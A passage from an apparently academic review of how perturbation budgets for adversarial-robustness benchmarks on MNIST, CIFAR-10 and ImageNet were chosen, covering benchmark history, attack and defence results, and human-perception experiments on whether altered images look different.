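Both ceilings are easy to compute because neither depends on what the altered images look like. The half-distance ceiling depends only on images in the dataset, while an attacker can make any image within the budget. The nearest image that people would label differently is almost certainly not in the dataset.

DEEPSEC's lower CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is just under the ceiling of 0.106, so it would pass the test. Even 0.2 would pass for a typical image. The nearest training image with another label is 0.479 away on average, which puts the ceiling at about 0.24. Yet Carlini and colleagues say in their guide to testing defences that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

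The same is true of the standard budgets. Both are below their ceilings, but people labeled some MNIST digits differently after changes of up to 0.3, and some CIFAR-10 images differently after changes of up to 8/255.

The distances also depend surprisingly little on whether the labels match the images. Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements after giving every image a random label. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest training image with a different label hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. The smallest distance fell from 0.212 to 0.125, but half of 0.125 is still 16 grey levels, twice the standard budget. Their theorem therefore implies that some classifier could reproduce all 50,000 random training labels and withstand every attack at 8/255.

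Such a classifier would have to memorise the images, since random labels give it no pattern to learn. L∞ makes this possible because two photographs count as far apart if they differ greatly in just one of their 3,072 values, as almost any two different photographs do, even if both show frogs. Yang and colleagues emphasise the fall in the smallest distance as a sign that real classes are better separated than random ones, but part of that fall probably comes from near-duplicates within a class, which random labelling can split between two classes.

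They also showed that ordinary neural networks can score almost perfectly when the test images are included in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 100% accuracy on unaltered test images and 99.99% under attack at 8/255. Without the test images, the most robust network in their comparison reached 84.7% and 52.3%. They concluded that current training methods generalise poorly, and that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict. They noted that the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, which suggests that the two do conflict, has overlapping classes and requires an attacker who can move each weak feature by at least twice its average value.

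This seems to contradict Bartoldson and colleagues, who put the practical limit at about 90%. But a network that has memorised the test set can keep an image's original label even when an attack changes what people see in it, and the benchmark counts that label as correct. A perfect robust score at 8/255 is possible, but probably only for a classifier whose labels for attacked images sometimes differ from the ones people would give.

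Yang and colleagues noted that their measurements concern particular datasets and do not guarantee perfect accuracy on new images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) gives one reason such a guarantee would be hard to get. An image can be far from every other class and even farther from the other images of its own class. A rule that copies the label of the nearest known image would then misclassify it, however well separated the classes are.

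The half-distance is also not a good guide to the size of perturbations to use in training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested whether accuracy would peak when the training radius matched the half-distance. The best radius was about twice the half-distance on an artificial two-dimensional problem and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

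### A radius for each image

A single budget can't suit every image equally well, so one alternative is to give each image its own radius. The theory of Bhagoji and colleagues allows for this, because the attacker's permitted changes can differ from image to image. Two images from different classes then conflict when their radii add up to at least the distance between them.

One could set each image's radius to just under half the distance to the nearest image of another class. This rule needs no human judgement and keeps the regions around images of different classes from overlapping, but the radii would be far too large. On CIFAR-10 they would average about 0.24, or 61 grey levels, which is more than DEEPSEC's 0.2. On MNIST they would average about 0.495, nearly enough to turn a digit solid grey.

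A useful radius would have to stay below ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives an image a new label, and only people can determine that size. They would have to judge many versions of each image, altered by someone trying to change its label, and even then a smaller edit that nobody tried might change it too. It takes less work to keep one radius and remove the images it doesn't suit, as Bartoldson and colleagues did when they recalculated their scores without the invalid images. Adversarial pruning, a training method that Yang and colleagues discuss, similarly removes training examples until the remaining classes are far enough apart, though it judges this by distance and not by what people see.

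It would be simpler to set the radii during training, enlarging them for images the network handles well and shrinking them for the rest. This could reduce the damage from training on pictures that no longer match their labels. But the radii would then reflect the network's performance, which may have little to do with what people see. They would also be useless for testing, because almost any network can score well when tested only on changes it is known to withstand.

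The choice of radii can greatly affect robust accuracy. Suppose a network withstands changes of up to 2, 6, 10 and 14 grey levels on four test images. At a fixed budget of 8, its robust accuracy is 50%. With individual radii of 1, 5, 9 and 13, it is 100%. Reversing the order of those radii brings it back to 50%, although the average radius is still 7. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same list of radii, fixed before either team trained a network. Anyone who adopted a new list would have to retest all the earlier networks.

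Researchers can avoid choosing one number by reporting accuracy over a range of budgets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which was designed to avoid the faults Carlini had found in DEEPSEC, presents its results as robustness curves. In the example, a curve of accuracy against budget would fall by a quarter just above each of 2, 6, 10 and 14 grey levels. The curve would show how the network's tolerance varies across the test set, but not which of those images had kept their labels at 14.

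## ImageNet: from one grey level to 16/255 to 4/255

ImageNet's first budget was much smaller than any of today's standard values and, unlike them, was based on the precision of 8-bit images. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave a photograph of a panda by shifting the pixel values by ε = 0.007. They described this as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The value 0.007 fits a scale about twice as wide, such as −1 to 1, where one grey level is about 0.0078, so each pixel moved by about one grey level.

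### Why one grey level is enough

This budget is based on the argument from sensor precision, that a classifier should ignore differences too fine for an 8-bit file to record. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the argument to problems with well-separated classes. It requires no judgement about human eyesight, and it leads directly to an L∞ limit because precision applies to each pixel value separately.

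Saving a picture as an 8-bit file erases any change of less than half a grey level, so an attacker can use such a change only by feeding unrounded numbers straight into the classifier. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) notes that this rounding can sometimes defeat the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues, because that attack looks for the smallest change that works. A change of one grey level survives rounding, so the panda's budget is already at the limit of what sensor precision can justify.

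Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to explain how such small changes can matter. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so a change δ affects the score as follows:

$$w^\top (x+\delta) = w^\top x + w^\top \delta$$

To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each of the n values then adds ε|wᵢ|, and if m is the average size of a weight, the total is

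$$w^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

GoogLeNet's input has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01, changing each value by one grey level would raise a linear score by 5.9. If the values instead moved up or down at random by the same amount, most of the effects would cancel. For weights of equal size, the score would typically change by about 0.015, which is smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. A classifier can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail against an attacker.

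The formula also shows that a budget's size in grey levels is a poor guide to its effect. The product εn is 196 for Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST budget of 0.25 and 590 for one grey level on ImageNet. If the average weight were the same, the invisible change to the panda would move a linear score three times as far as the easily visible change to a digit. Real networks are only partly linear, and their weights may well be smaller when they have more inputs, so εn does not predict accuracy.

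### Sixteen grey levels

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed with a phone. Many did, but sensor precision was little help in setting the budget, because a change of one grey level would probably have had little chance of surviving the printer and the camera.

To choose a budget, they attacked Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, with values from 2 to 128 grey levels. The fast gradient sign method halved its accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to 32 and fell almost to zero at 128, where the noise made pictures unrecognisable to people. They limited their remaining experiments to 16, because such changes are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)" and already fool the classifier often. They cited no experiment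 for the statement about perception, and how often the changes fool the classifier has no bearing on whether labels stay the same.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the same three researchers, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), tried to defend Inception v3 against these changes by training it partly on adversarial images. They drew a new budget between 0 and 16 for each image, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. The one-step and iterative attacks in the table both targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

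| Network and attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Adversarial training, one step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary training, iterative | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training, iterative | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The adversarially trained network did almost as well against one-step attacks as on unaltered photographs (77.6%). But the ordinary network did better against them at 16/255 than at 4/255, the same sign of a weak attack that appeared in DEEPSEC's results. The iterative attack defeated both networks at 16/255, and the adversarially trained one was only two points ahead at 4/255, so reducing the budget to 4/255 would not have made this defence effective.

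In 2017 Google Brain organised a contest at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Entrants submitted 107 defences and 156 attacks, which the organisers ran against each other on 5,000 new photographs. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew the budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They told the attacks the budget but did not let them query the defences. Kurakin and colleagues report that the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy but scored only 11.8% against the attack most effective against it. The defence in 24th place had the highest worst-case score, 53.6%. These scores combine all four budgets, so they don't show how much harder 16/255 was than 4/255.

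*CAAD 2018* (2018), a participant's account of the contest rules, explains the range from 4 to 16 as keeping changes "visually imperceptible". This is stronger than the 2016 claim, which allowed for visible noise. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the winning team trained a network to clean up images from 14 kinds of attack, all at ε = 16, the top of the range.

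### Defences tested at 16/255

The next ImageNet defences reported their main results at 16/255. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) extended adversarial training with a penalty for differences between a network's scores for an image and for its attacked version. They described L∞ limits as a simplified task that suits benchmarks, and expected realistic attackers to behave differently. That is a reason to use a fixed limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 16/255 rather than another value.

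*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) followed the same test procedure and called ε = 16 "a challenging case for defenders". The researchers had noticed that small pixel changes grow into strong noise inside a network, so they added filters between its layers to remove it. They wanted perturbations to be either invisible or harmless to recognition, which in practice means that the correct label stays the same.

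Both teams used targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to produce one particular wrong label. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who may produce any wrong label can win by making a network confuse two similar breeds of dog, which they did not consider meaningful. But a targeted attack is also easier to withstand. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested logit pairing with both kinds:

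| Defence at 16/255 | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Kannan and colleagues) | Targeted, up to 10 steps | 3.9% |
| Logit pairing (Kannan and colleagues) | Targeted, up to 10 steps | 27.9% |
| Logit pairing (Engstrom and colleagues) | Targeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
| Logit pairing (Engstrom and colleagues) | Any wrong label, up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% |
| Feature denoising (Xie and colleagues) | Targeted, 10 steps | 55.7% |
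| Feature denoising (Xie and colleagues) | Targeted, 2,000 steps | 42.6% |

Engstrom and colleagues tested the networks that Kannan's team had released. These networks had mainly slowed the attacker's search. With enough steps, the attack succeeded about as often as it did on an undefended network. Kannan's team accepted the result but said that its published figure came from other, unreleased networks.

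Feature denoising did much better, but the filters account for only a small part of the improvement. Without them, the same network scored 52.5% under the ten-step attack, compared with 3.9% for Kannan and colleagues' adversarially trained network at the same budget. The two teams used different networks, and Xie and colleagues trained only on attacked images, while Kannan and colleagues also used unaltered ones. Much of the difficulty at 16/255 in early 2018 therefore came from how the networks were trained.

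In a 2018 contest, a network based on feature denoising kept 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers under an all-or-nothing rule, about ten percentage points more than the runner-up.

### A cat and a shower curtain

All these scores rest on the assumption that a change of 16/255 leaves the correct label alone. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* disputes this with an example from *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018). Co and colleagues took patterns that computer artists use to generate natural-looking textures and laid them over ImageNet photographs at ε = 16/255. The patterns did not depend on the photograph or the network. The most effective one made Inception v3 mislabel 73.2% of 5,000 photographs, compared with typically 27% for random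 noise of the same size.

In one case, a classifier gave "tabby" a probability of 70.6% before the pattern was added. Afterwards, its top label was "shower curtain" at 23.6%, ahead of "tabby" at 15.7%. According to *Fundamental Tradeoffs*, the pattern makes the cat look like a print on a shower curtain. On that reading, the new label is defensible, because ImageNet has classes for both shower curtains and tabby cats. The wider set of labels also fits that reading, since the classifier was almost evenly split between cats (35.4% across three labels) and patterned cloth (37.6% across "shower curtain" and "quilt").

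But these probabilities come from a classifier, and Co and colleagues counted its prediction as a mistake. They used the L∞ limit as a proxy for the true label staying the same. The example doesn't show that people would see a shower curtain, so it is weaker evidence than the human labels collected for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Some ImageNet classes, such as quilts and window screens, are largely defined by texture, and a faint pattern over the whole image can imitate a texture without changing the shape of any object. CIFAR-10 hardly has this problem. When one of Co and colleagues' striped patterns fooled the classifier, the predicted label was "window screen" 37.8% of the time, though most patterns did not push images strongly towards any one class. Co and colleagues also observed that coarse patterns look more visible than fine ones of the same L∞ size, a difference that the budget does not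 measure.

### The move to 4/255

4/255 was already in the 2016 tables and was the smallest budget in the 2017 contest. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (July 2019) used it as a main setting, reporting ImageNet results at both 4/255 and 16/255 for a method that trains the loss to behave almost linearly near each image. The researchers could compare their method with other teams' published networks at 16/255, but had to recreate the competing networks themselves at 4/255, which suggests that the smaller budget was not yet usual. RobustBench later adopted 4/255 as its only L∞ budget for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues explain that they took their budgets from the literature, where budgets are meant to keep the true label the same.

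It is less clear why researchers moved to 4/255. They may have wanted less visible perturbations, since a change of four grey levels is harder to see than one of sixteen. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, people usually recognised bird photographs attacked at 8/255 as altered, so 16/255 was probably never imperceptible in general. But RobustBench's stated aim is to preserve labels, and researchers had defended 16/255 on similar grounds. Concern about labels could still have favoured a smaller budget, especially since some of ImageNet's thousand classes are very alike.

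The computation needed for training is another possible reason for the smaller budget. Xie and colleagues needed 52 hours on 128 graphics processors to train their larger baseline network, because each update to the network required 30 attack steps first. They moved pixels by one grey level per step, so reaching the edge of the ball took at least 16 steps, and at 4/255 it would take only four. But a team can also save computation by taking bigger steps, as Kannan and colleagues did with steps of two grey levels. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* reports training five times faster on ImageNet by changing the method. The amount of computation is a better explanation for why few teams trained such networks than for the budgets they chose.

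Low scores seem the most likely reason for the move to 4/255. A benchmark is of little use if nearly every method scores close to zero, as logit pairing did at 16/255 once Engstrom and colleagues attacked it properly. Feature denoising scored respectably, but only against attacks aimed at a randomly chosen label. RobustBench has a stricter rule that counts any wrong label as a failure, even a confusion between two dog breeds, and a smaller budget would partly make up for this. This explanation is an inference from the scores and the timing. If it is right, 4/255 reflects what networks could withstand as much as what people see.

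### What happens to a budget when the image grows

The L2 budget for ImageNet has a clearer origin. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained robust networks to generate and edit images. They took the "relatively standard" L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and scaled it for other datasets roughly in proportion to √d, where d is the number of values in an image.

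To see why, enlarge a CIFAR-10 picture from 32 to 224 pixels on each side by replacing every pixel with a block of 7 by 7 identical ones. Every change δᵢ to the small picture now appears 49 times in the enlarged change δ′:

$$\|\delta'\|_2 = \sqrt{49 \textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} = 7\,\|\delta\|_2 \qquad\qquad \|\delta'\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| = \|\delta\|_\infty$$

The L2 budget therefore grows from 0.5 to 3.5. Each budget is enough to change every value in its picture by 2.3 grey levels. The rule also keeps the fraction of the picture that an attacker can replace the same. On ImageNet, 3.5 is enough to move 12 values across their full range, which is less than 0.01% of the picture. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* shows a photograph in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, though a smaller object would take less.

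Santurkar and colleagues applied their rule loosely. They used 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet, the nine-class subset, but 3 for the full dataset, although both have images of the same size. They used 5 for sets of photographs such as horses and zebras. They lacked the computing power to search for better values and said the exact number mattered little, since a CIFAR-10 network trained at 1.0 gave almost the same results as one trained at 0.5. That defence is reasonable for making pictures but would be much less convincing on a leaderboard, where the test budget directly affects the score. They also suggested that researchers might one day set ε by aiming for a desired accuracy under attack, which would tie the budget to the network's ability rather than to the image's label.

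An L∞ budget needs no such scaling, because enlarging a picture does not change its largest pixel difference. Multiplying 8/255 by seven would give 56/255, more than a fifth of the pixel range. But on a real ImageNet photograph, an attacker can make every change that was possible on the small picture, block by block, and many finer ones by changing each of the 49 pixels in a block separately. In the linear formula, 49 times as many values means 49 times the effect at the same ε and average weight. This is a reason to expect lower robust accuracy on larger images, but it doesn't lead to 4/255 either, because keeping εn at its CIFAR-10 level would require a budget of about a sixth of a grey level.

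ImageNet classifiers also vary in resolution. Many take images of 224 by 224 pixels, but Inception v3 takes 299 by 299, which gives an attacker 78% more values to change. Croce and colleagues let each model on RobustBench use its own resolution and apply a budget of 4/255 to all of them, measured after any resizing, reasoning that an L∞ limit applies to each value independently. They treat resolution as a design choice, like architecture, but acknowledge that the attacker's search space is not fully comparable between models. An L2 budget would be harder to share, because it would have to be a third larger at 299 pixels than at 224 to allow the same typical change per value.

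RobustBench scores ImageNet models on a fixed sample of 5,000 validation images. In one early result, a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, correctly labeled 52.9% of the unaltered images and 25.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Xie and colleagues had reported 42.6% accuracy at 16/255 in 2018, but with a much larger network and against attacks that had to produce a randomly chosen label.

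## Experiments on whether people notice the perturbations

Many papers describe the changes allowed by a standard budget as invisible without testing this on people. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) reviewed how 32 papers measured the size of a change. Twenty-seven of them, each with more than 100 citations, used a pixel norm such as L2 or L∞. About a fifth of these 27 assumed, without evidence, that the norm matched human perception. Half used it because earlier papers had done so, and the rest gave no reason.

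"Invisible" can also mean several things, which need separate experiments. A person may tell an altered picture from its original when shown both, but see nothing odd in the altered one alone. People can notice a change and still see the same object, and a change they miss can still influence them slightly.

### Comparing a picture with its original

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person reliably detects. Sen and colleagues measured it for three ImageNet photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change in steps and submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. They could step back to the original at any time, and spent about a minute on each trial. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept the results of the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

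Most of the changes moved a chosen set of s pixel values by the same number of grey levels, a, towards the middle of the range. For any p above zero, the size of such a change in the pixel p-norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Setting p = 2 gives the L2 norm, and the L∞ norm is the limit as p grows. If people noticed a change once its p-norm reached a fixed threshold, two changes to the same number of values would become visible at the same a for any p. Sen and colleagues could therefore test every p-norm at once.

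| Picture | What changed | Values changed | Median threshold in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | All colours in a small central rectangle | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | All colours in a large central square | 30,603 | 12 |
| Panda | Red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All colours of scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
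| Panda | All colours in a large central square | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | Every value in the picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

The first two rows alone rule out every p-norm. People noticed a change around the cat's eyes at 37 grey levels, but needed 62 when the same number of red values changed at scattered points. In the last two rows, changing more values made the change harder to see, which also contradicts the norms. Sen and colleagues suspected that the edge of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

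The 3-norm fitted the thresholds best, though they still varied a lot. Two other measures, earth mover's distance and structural similarity, also failed to match the thresholds. Structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and local structure, was designed to predict how people judge image quality.

Sen and colleagues also tested noise from real attacks. The median participant noticed noise from the fast gradient sign method on the panda when it changed each value by about four grey levels, which is today's ImageNet budget. Noise from PGD on the macaw became noticeable at an L2 length equivalent to changing every value by two grey levels. So people who can switch between the original and perturbed images may well notice changes within the standard budget. The one-grey-level change in the 2014 panda demonstration was well below the median threshold.

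Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, gave people much less time. Participants recruited online saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then another picture for a second. They had to say whether the two were the same or different. The pairs consisted of an ImageNet photograph and a version altered to fool a network that had been trained against that type of attack. The team collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, using three budgets for each of seven attacks. Four of the attacks gave these rates of "different" answers:

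| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8 grey levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (2.4, 4.7 and 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Shifting its colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |

Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different. If they guessed "different" at this rate whenever they saw no change, they actually detected about 3% of the L∞ changes at 2/255, 7% at 4/255 and 36% at 8/255. On this test, changes at the ImageNet budget of 4/255 were close to invisible, but changes at 8/255 were not.

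The two experiments had different results at 4/255 partly because the participants did different tasks. Noticing a change as it grows on the screen is probably easier than comparing two pictures from memory across a blank gap. The experiments also used different attacks and pictures, and Sen and colleagues' figure for the fast gradient sign method comes from a single photograph.

### A learned measure of visible difference

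Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a measure of distance that would treat all these attacks alike. They used LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which compares two pictures by their effects inside a neural network. Each picture goes through the network, and φ(x) is the list of activations from all its layers, rescaled so that no layer dominates merely because of its size. The distance is

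$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

The network can be an ordinary image classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best match to people's answers from AlexNet, with a correlation of 0.94 between an attack's average distance and the share of its pairs that people called different. Even an untrained network matched people's answers better than L2 distance did.

This correlation compares averages for each attack at a given budget, so it does not show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice a change in a particular picture. Part of the correlation is also expected, because a larger budget usually increases both the LPIPS distance and the chance that people notice.

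Sen and colleagues had tried a similar measure, distance in the last hidden layer of Inception v3, but it fitted people's thresholds worse than the best pixel norms did. On the macaw, PGD noise at the threshold of visibility had a median distance of 13.6 in that layer, compared with 1.8 for scattered red dots. The PGD noise was designed to fool Inception v3, so it had a large effect near the network's output. LPIPS may have done better because it includes early layers, and because Laidlaw and colleagues measured it on a different network from the ones they attacked with pixel norms.

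An attacker can also exploit LPIPS, a learned measure of the distance between images. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that search for harmful changes within a fixed LPIPS distance. At a limit of 0.5, people said the original and altered images looked different in 9% of pairs from one attack and 27% from the other. The first attack may have stayed further below the limit, but the same LPIPS limit does not guarantee that changes will be equally visible.

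LPIPS was still useful for training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues let an attacker choose the most effective of five attacks for each picture. A network trained within an LPIPS limit kept 32.5% accuracy, while one trained in L∞ kept 0.5% and one trained in L2 kept 12.3%. But against L∞ attacks alone at 4/255, the L∞ network was more accurate than the LPIPS network, with 55.7% compared to 45.0%. So a network trained for one pixel budget can do well on the matching test and still fail on other changes that people would hardly notice.

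### Judging a picture on its own

Someone checking pictures for tampering usually doesn't have the originals. The survey by Redgrave and Czajka asked about one picture at a time, and people usually recognised bird photographs attacked at 8/255 as altered. But each participant saw ten photographs in five versions each and could compare the versions from memory. Four of the five versions were altered, so anyone who assumed that most of the pictures were altered would also have been right.

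*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which proposes an attack on AI models that process pictures and text, reports much lower rates. Participants labelled 50 pictures, half of them altered, as perturbed or clean. They flagged 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

Rates like these are hard to interpret without knowing how often people flag clean pictures, because someone who flags 40% of both clean and perturbed pictures isn't telling them apart. In the 2026 study, people also made more mistakes on clean pictures when the budget was 8/255, which suggests they were guessing more.

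*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) presents a method that adds noise to pictures so that others cannot easily use them to customise an image generator. In its user study, people had an error rate of 39.2% at 8/255 and 65.0% at 4/255. The paper describes the result at 4/255 as chance level, but random guessing between two equally likely answers would give an error rate of 50%. The higher rate suggests that people tended to mistake altered pictures for clean ones.

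Visibility also depends on the attack, even at the same budget. In a second test in the 2026 study, ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. The researchers told them that half of the pictures were altered, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The participants picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. The test ranks the attacks by how visible their changes are, but it doesn't measure how often people would notice them.

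*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks that have no pixel budget, avoids some of these difficulties. Each participant rates how modified 106 pictures look, including six attention checks, instead of choosing between "modified" and "unmodified". The pictures are assigned at random, so a participant may never see both versions of the same one. Everyone rates real pictures as well as altered ones, so the researchers can see how suspicious people are of unaltered pictures.

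### Screen size and viewing distance

How visible a perturbation is depends partly on how large the picture appears to the viewer, which a budget in grey levels doesn't specify. On a typical desktop monitor, a CIFAR-10 picture at its original size is less than a centimetre wide. From 60 centimetres away, each pixel is close to the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve, so noise that varies from pixel to pixel tends to blur together. Enlarging the picture to 15 centimetres turns each pixel into a block nearly half a centimetre wide and makes the noise much easier to see.

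Both Sen and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues ran their experiments online, where participants used their own screens and chose their own viewing distance. Sen and colleagues report that no participant used a phone, but neither study shows how much its results would change with distance or display. Their percentages reflect how their participants typically viewed images and may not hold under other conditions.

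Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, observed that some of their attacks exploited dark regions of the picture, where a small change in pixel values can look larger. They also controlled viewing conditions more strictly than the online studies did. Participants sat 61 centimetres from the screen in a dimmed room, and each picture was about 15 centimetres wide.

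### Whether a change affects what people see

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether attacks designed for networks could also mislead people. They took ImageNet photographs from three pairs of classes (dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbages) and altered each one so that ten networks would mistake it for the other class in its pair. They added a layer to the front of each network that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They chose a budget of 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet budget, so that the changes would be noticeable but too small to alter which class a person saw when given time to look.

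The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. For comparison, the researchers flipped the same noise upside down before adding it to the picture, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture's contents.

Most participants made more mistakes with the matched noise than with the flipped noise. For cats and dogs, this was true of 22 of the 35 people tested. In a later analysis of the same data, the average increase in errors was probably between four and nine percentage points. The noise also influenced people when neither answer was right. When they had to label an airplane as either a cat or a dog, for example, they picked the animal targeted by the noise more often than they would have by chance. Those pictures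 had a budget of 40/255.

The later analysis appears in Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, by many of the same researchers. They also repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was still higher with the matched noise (13.5% compared with 8.9%). They acknowledged that at 32/255 the noise may work partly by hiding useful details.

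Their main experiments used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, which include the standard values for colour pictures. Each of three experiments had nearly 400 online participants, who looked at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they wanted. In one experiment, the researchers altered one copy of an omelette photograph towards "cat" and the second towards another class, then asked which looked more like a cat. In other rounds they asked about the other class, so always choosing the cleaner picture would give no advantage.

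At 2/255, people chose the version that the attack favoured in 52% of trials, the rate expected if the perturbation decided 4% of their choices and they guessed the rest. A neural network that the attack had not been designed for chose that version 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable even at 2/255. It grew with the budget but stayed small, averaging five to seven percentage points above chance across the four budgets.

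When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered pictures and asked what they were, people made relatively few mistakes, even at 16/255. People can slightly favor one of two nearly identical omelette pictures in a forced choice and still agree that both show omelettes, so the original label would still be correct for a robustness test.

Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people and networks agree. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often anticipate the label a network would give to strange pictures, some of which look like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argued that much of this agreement came from the limited choice of answers and from educated guesses based on features such as colour. When they controlled for these factors,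 agreement fell to near chance. Most of these pictures were quite unlike photographs with a little added noise, so the criticism does not directly refute Veerabadran and colleagues. Their reversed question also guards against some kinds of guessing.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by attacking adversarially trained networks. Online participants saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dog, bird or crab. People almost always still chose the original class when the attack targeted an ordinary network. When it targeted a network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, and the attack itself had an L2 budget of 30, they chose a different class about 90% of the time.

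The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen class. At the same budget, people gave the targeted label about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target class, with the same limit on L2 distance, had no such effect.

Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small because people still recognise pictures after random changes of that length, but they are large by the standards of robustness tests. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 length of 30 equals changing all 150,528 values by about 20 grey levels, and is ten times the budget used to train the network. Changing every value by the full standard L∞ budget of 4/255 gives an L2 length of only 6.1, so the result does not show that people would misread ImageNet pictures at that budget.

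The experiment gives controlled support to the idea that attacks on robust networks change more of what people see, because only the attacked network differed between conditions, while the starting pictures, budget and viewing time were matched. The effect hardly changed as viewing time ranged from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which makes it unlikely that people were only misreading a brief glimpse. Elsayed and colleagues could say that they had fooled people because viewers with more time generally saw the original class. If people still see the new class after a long look, it is more natural to say that the picture's label has changed.

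### Whether an attacker needs to stay invisible

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, grouped real attackers by the limits on the pictures they can submit. Some must make changes that nobody can detect, some only have to preserve the content or avoid suspicion, and others can submit anything that carries their message, or anything at all. The team could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes.

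Their clearest counterexample is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will accept obvious changes, such as a cropped picture or an added border, as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already make such changes, and some film a television screen.

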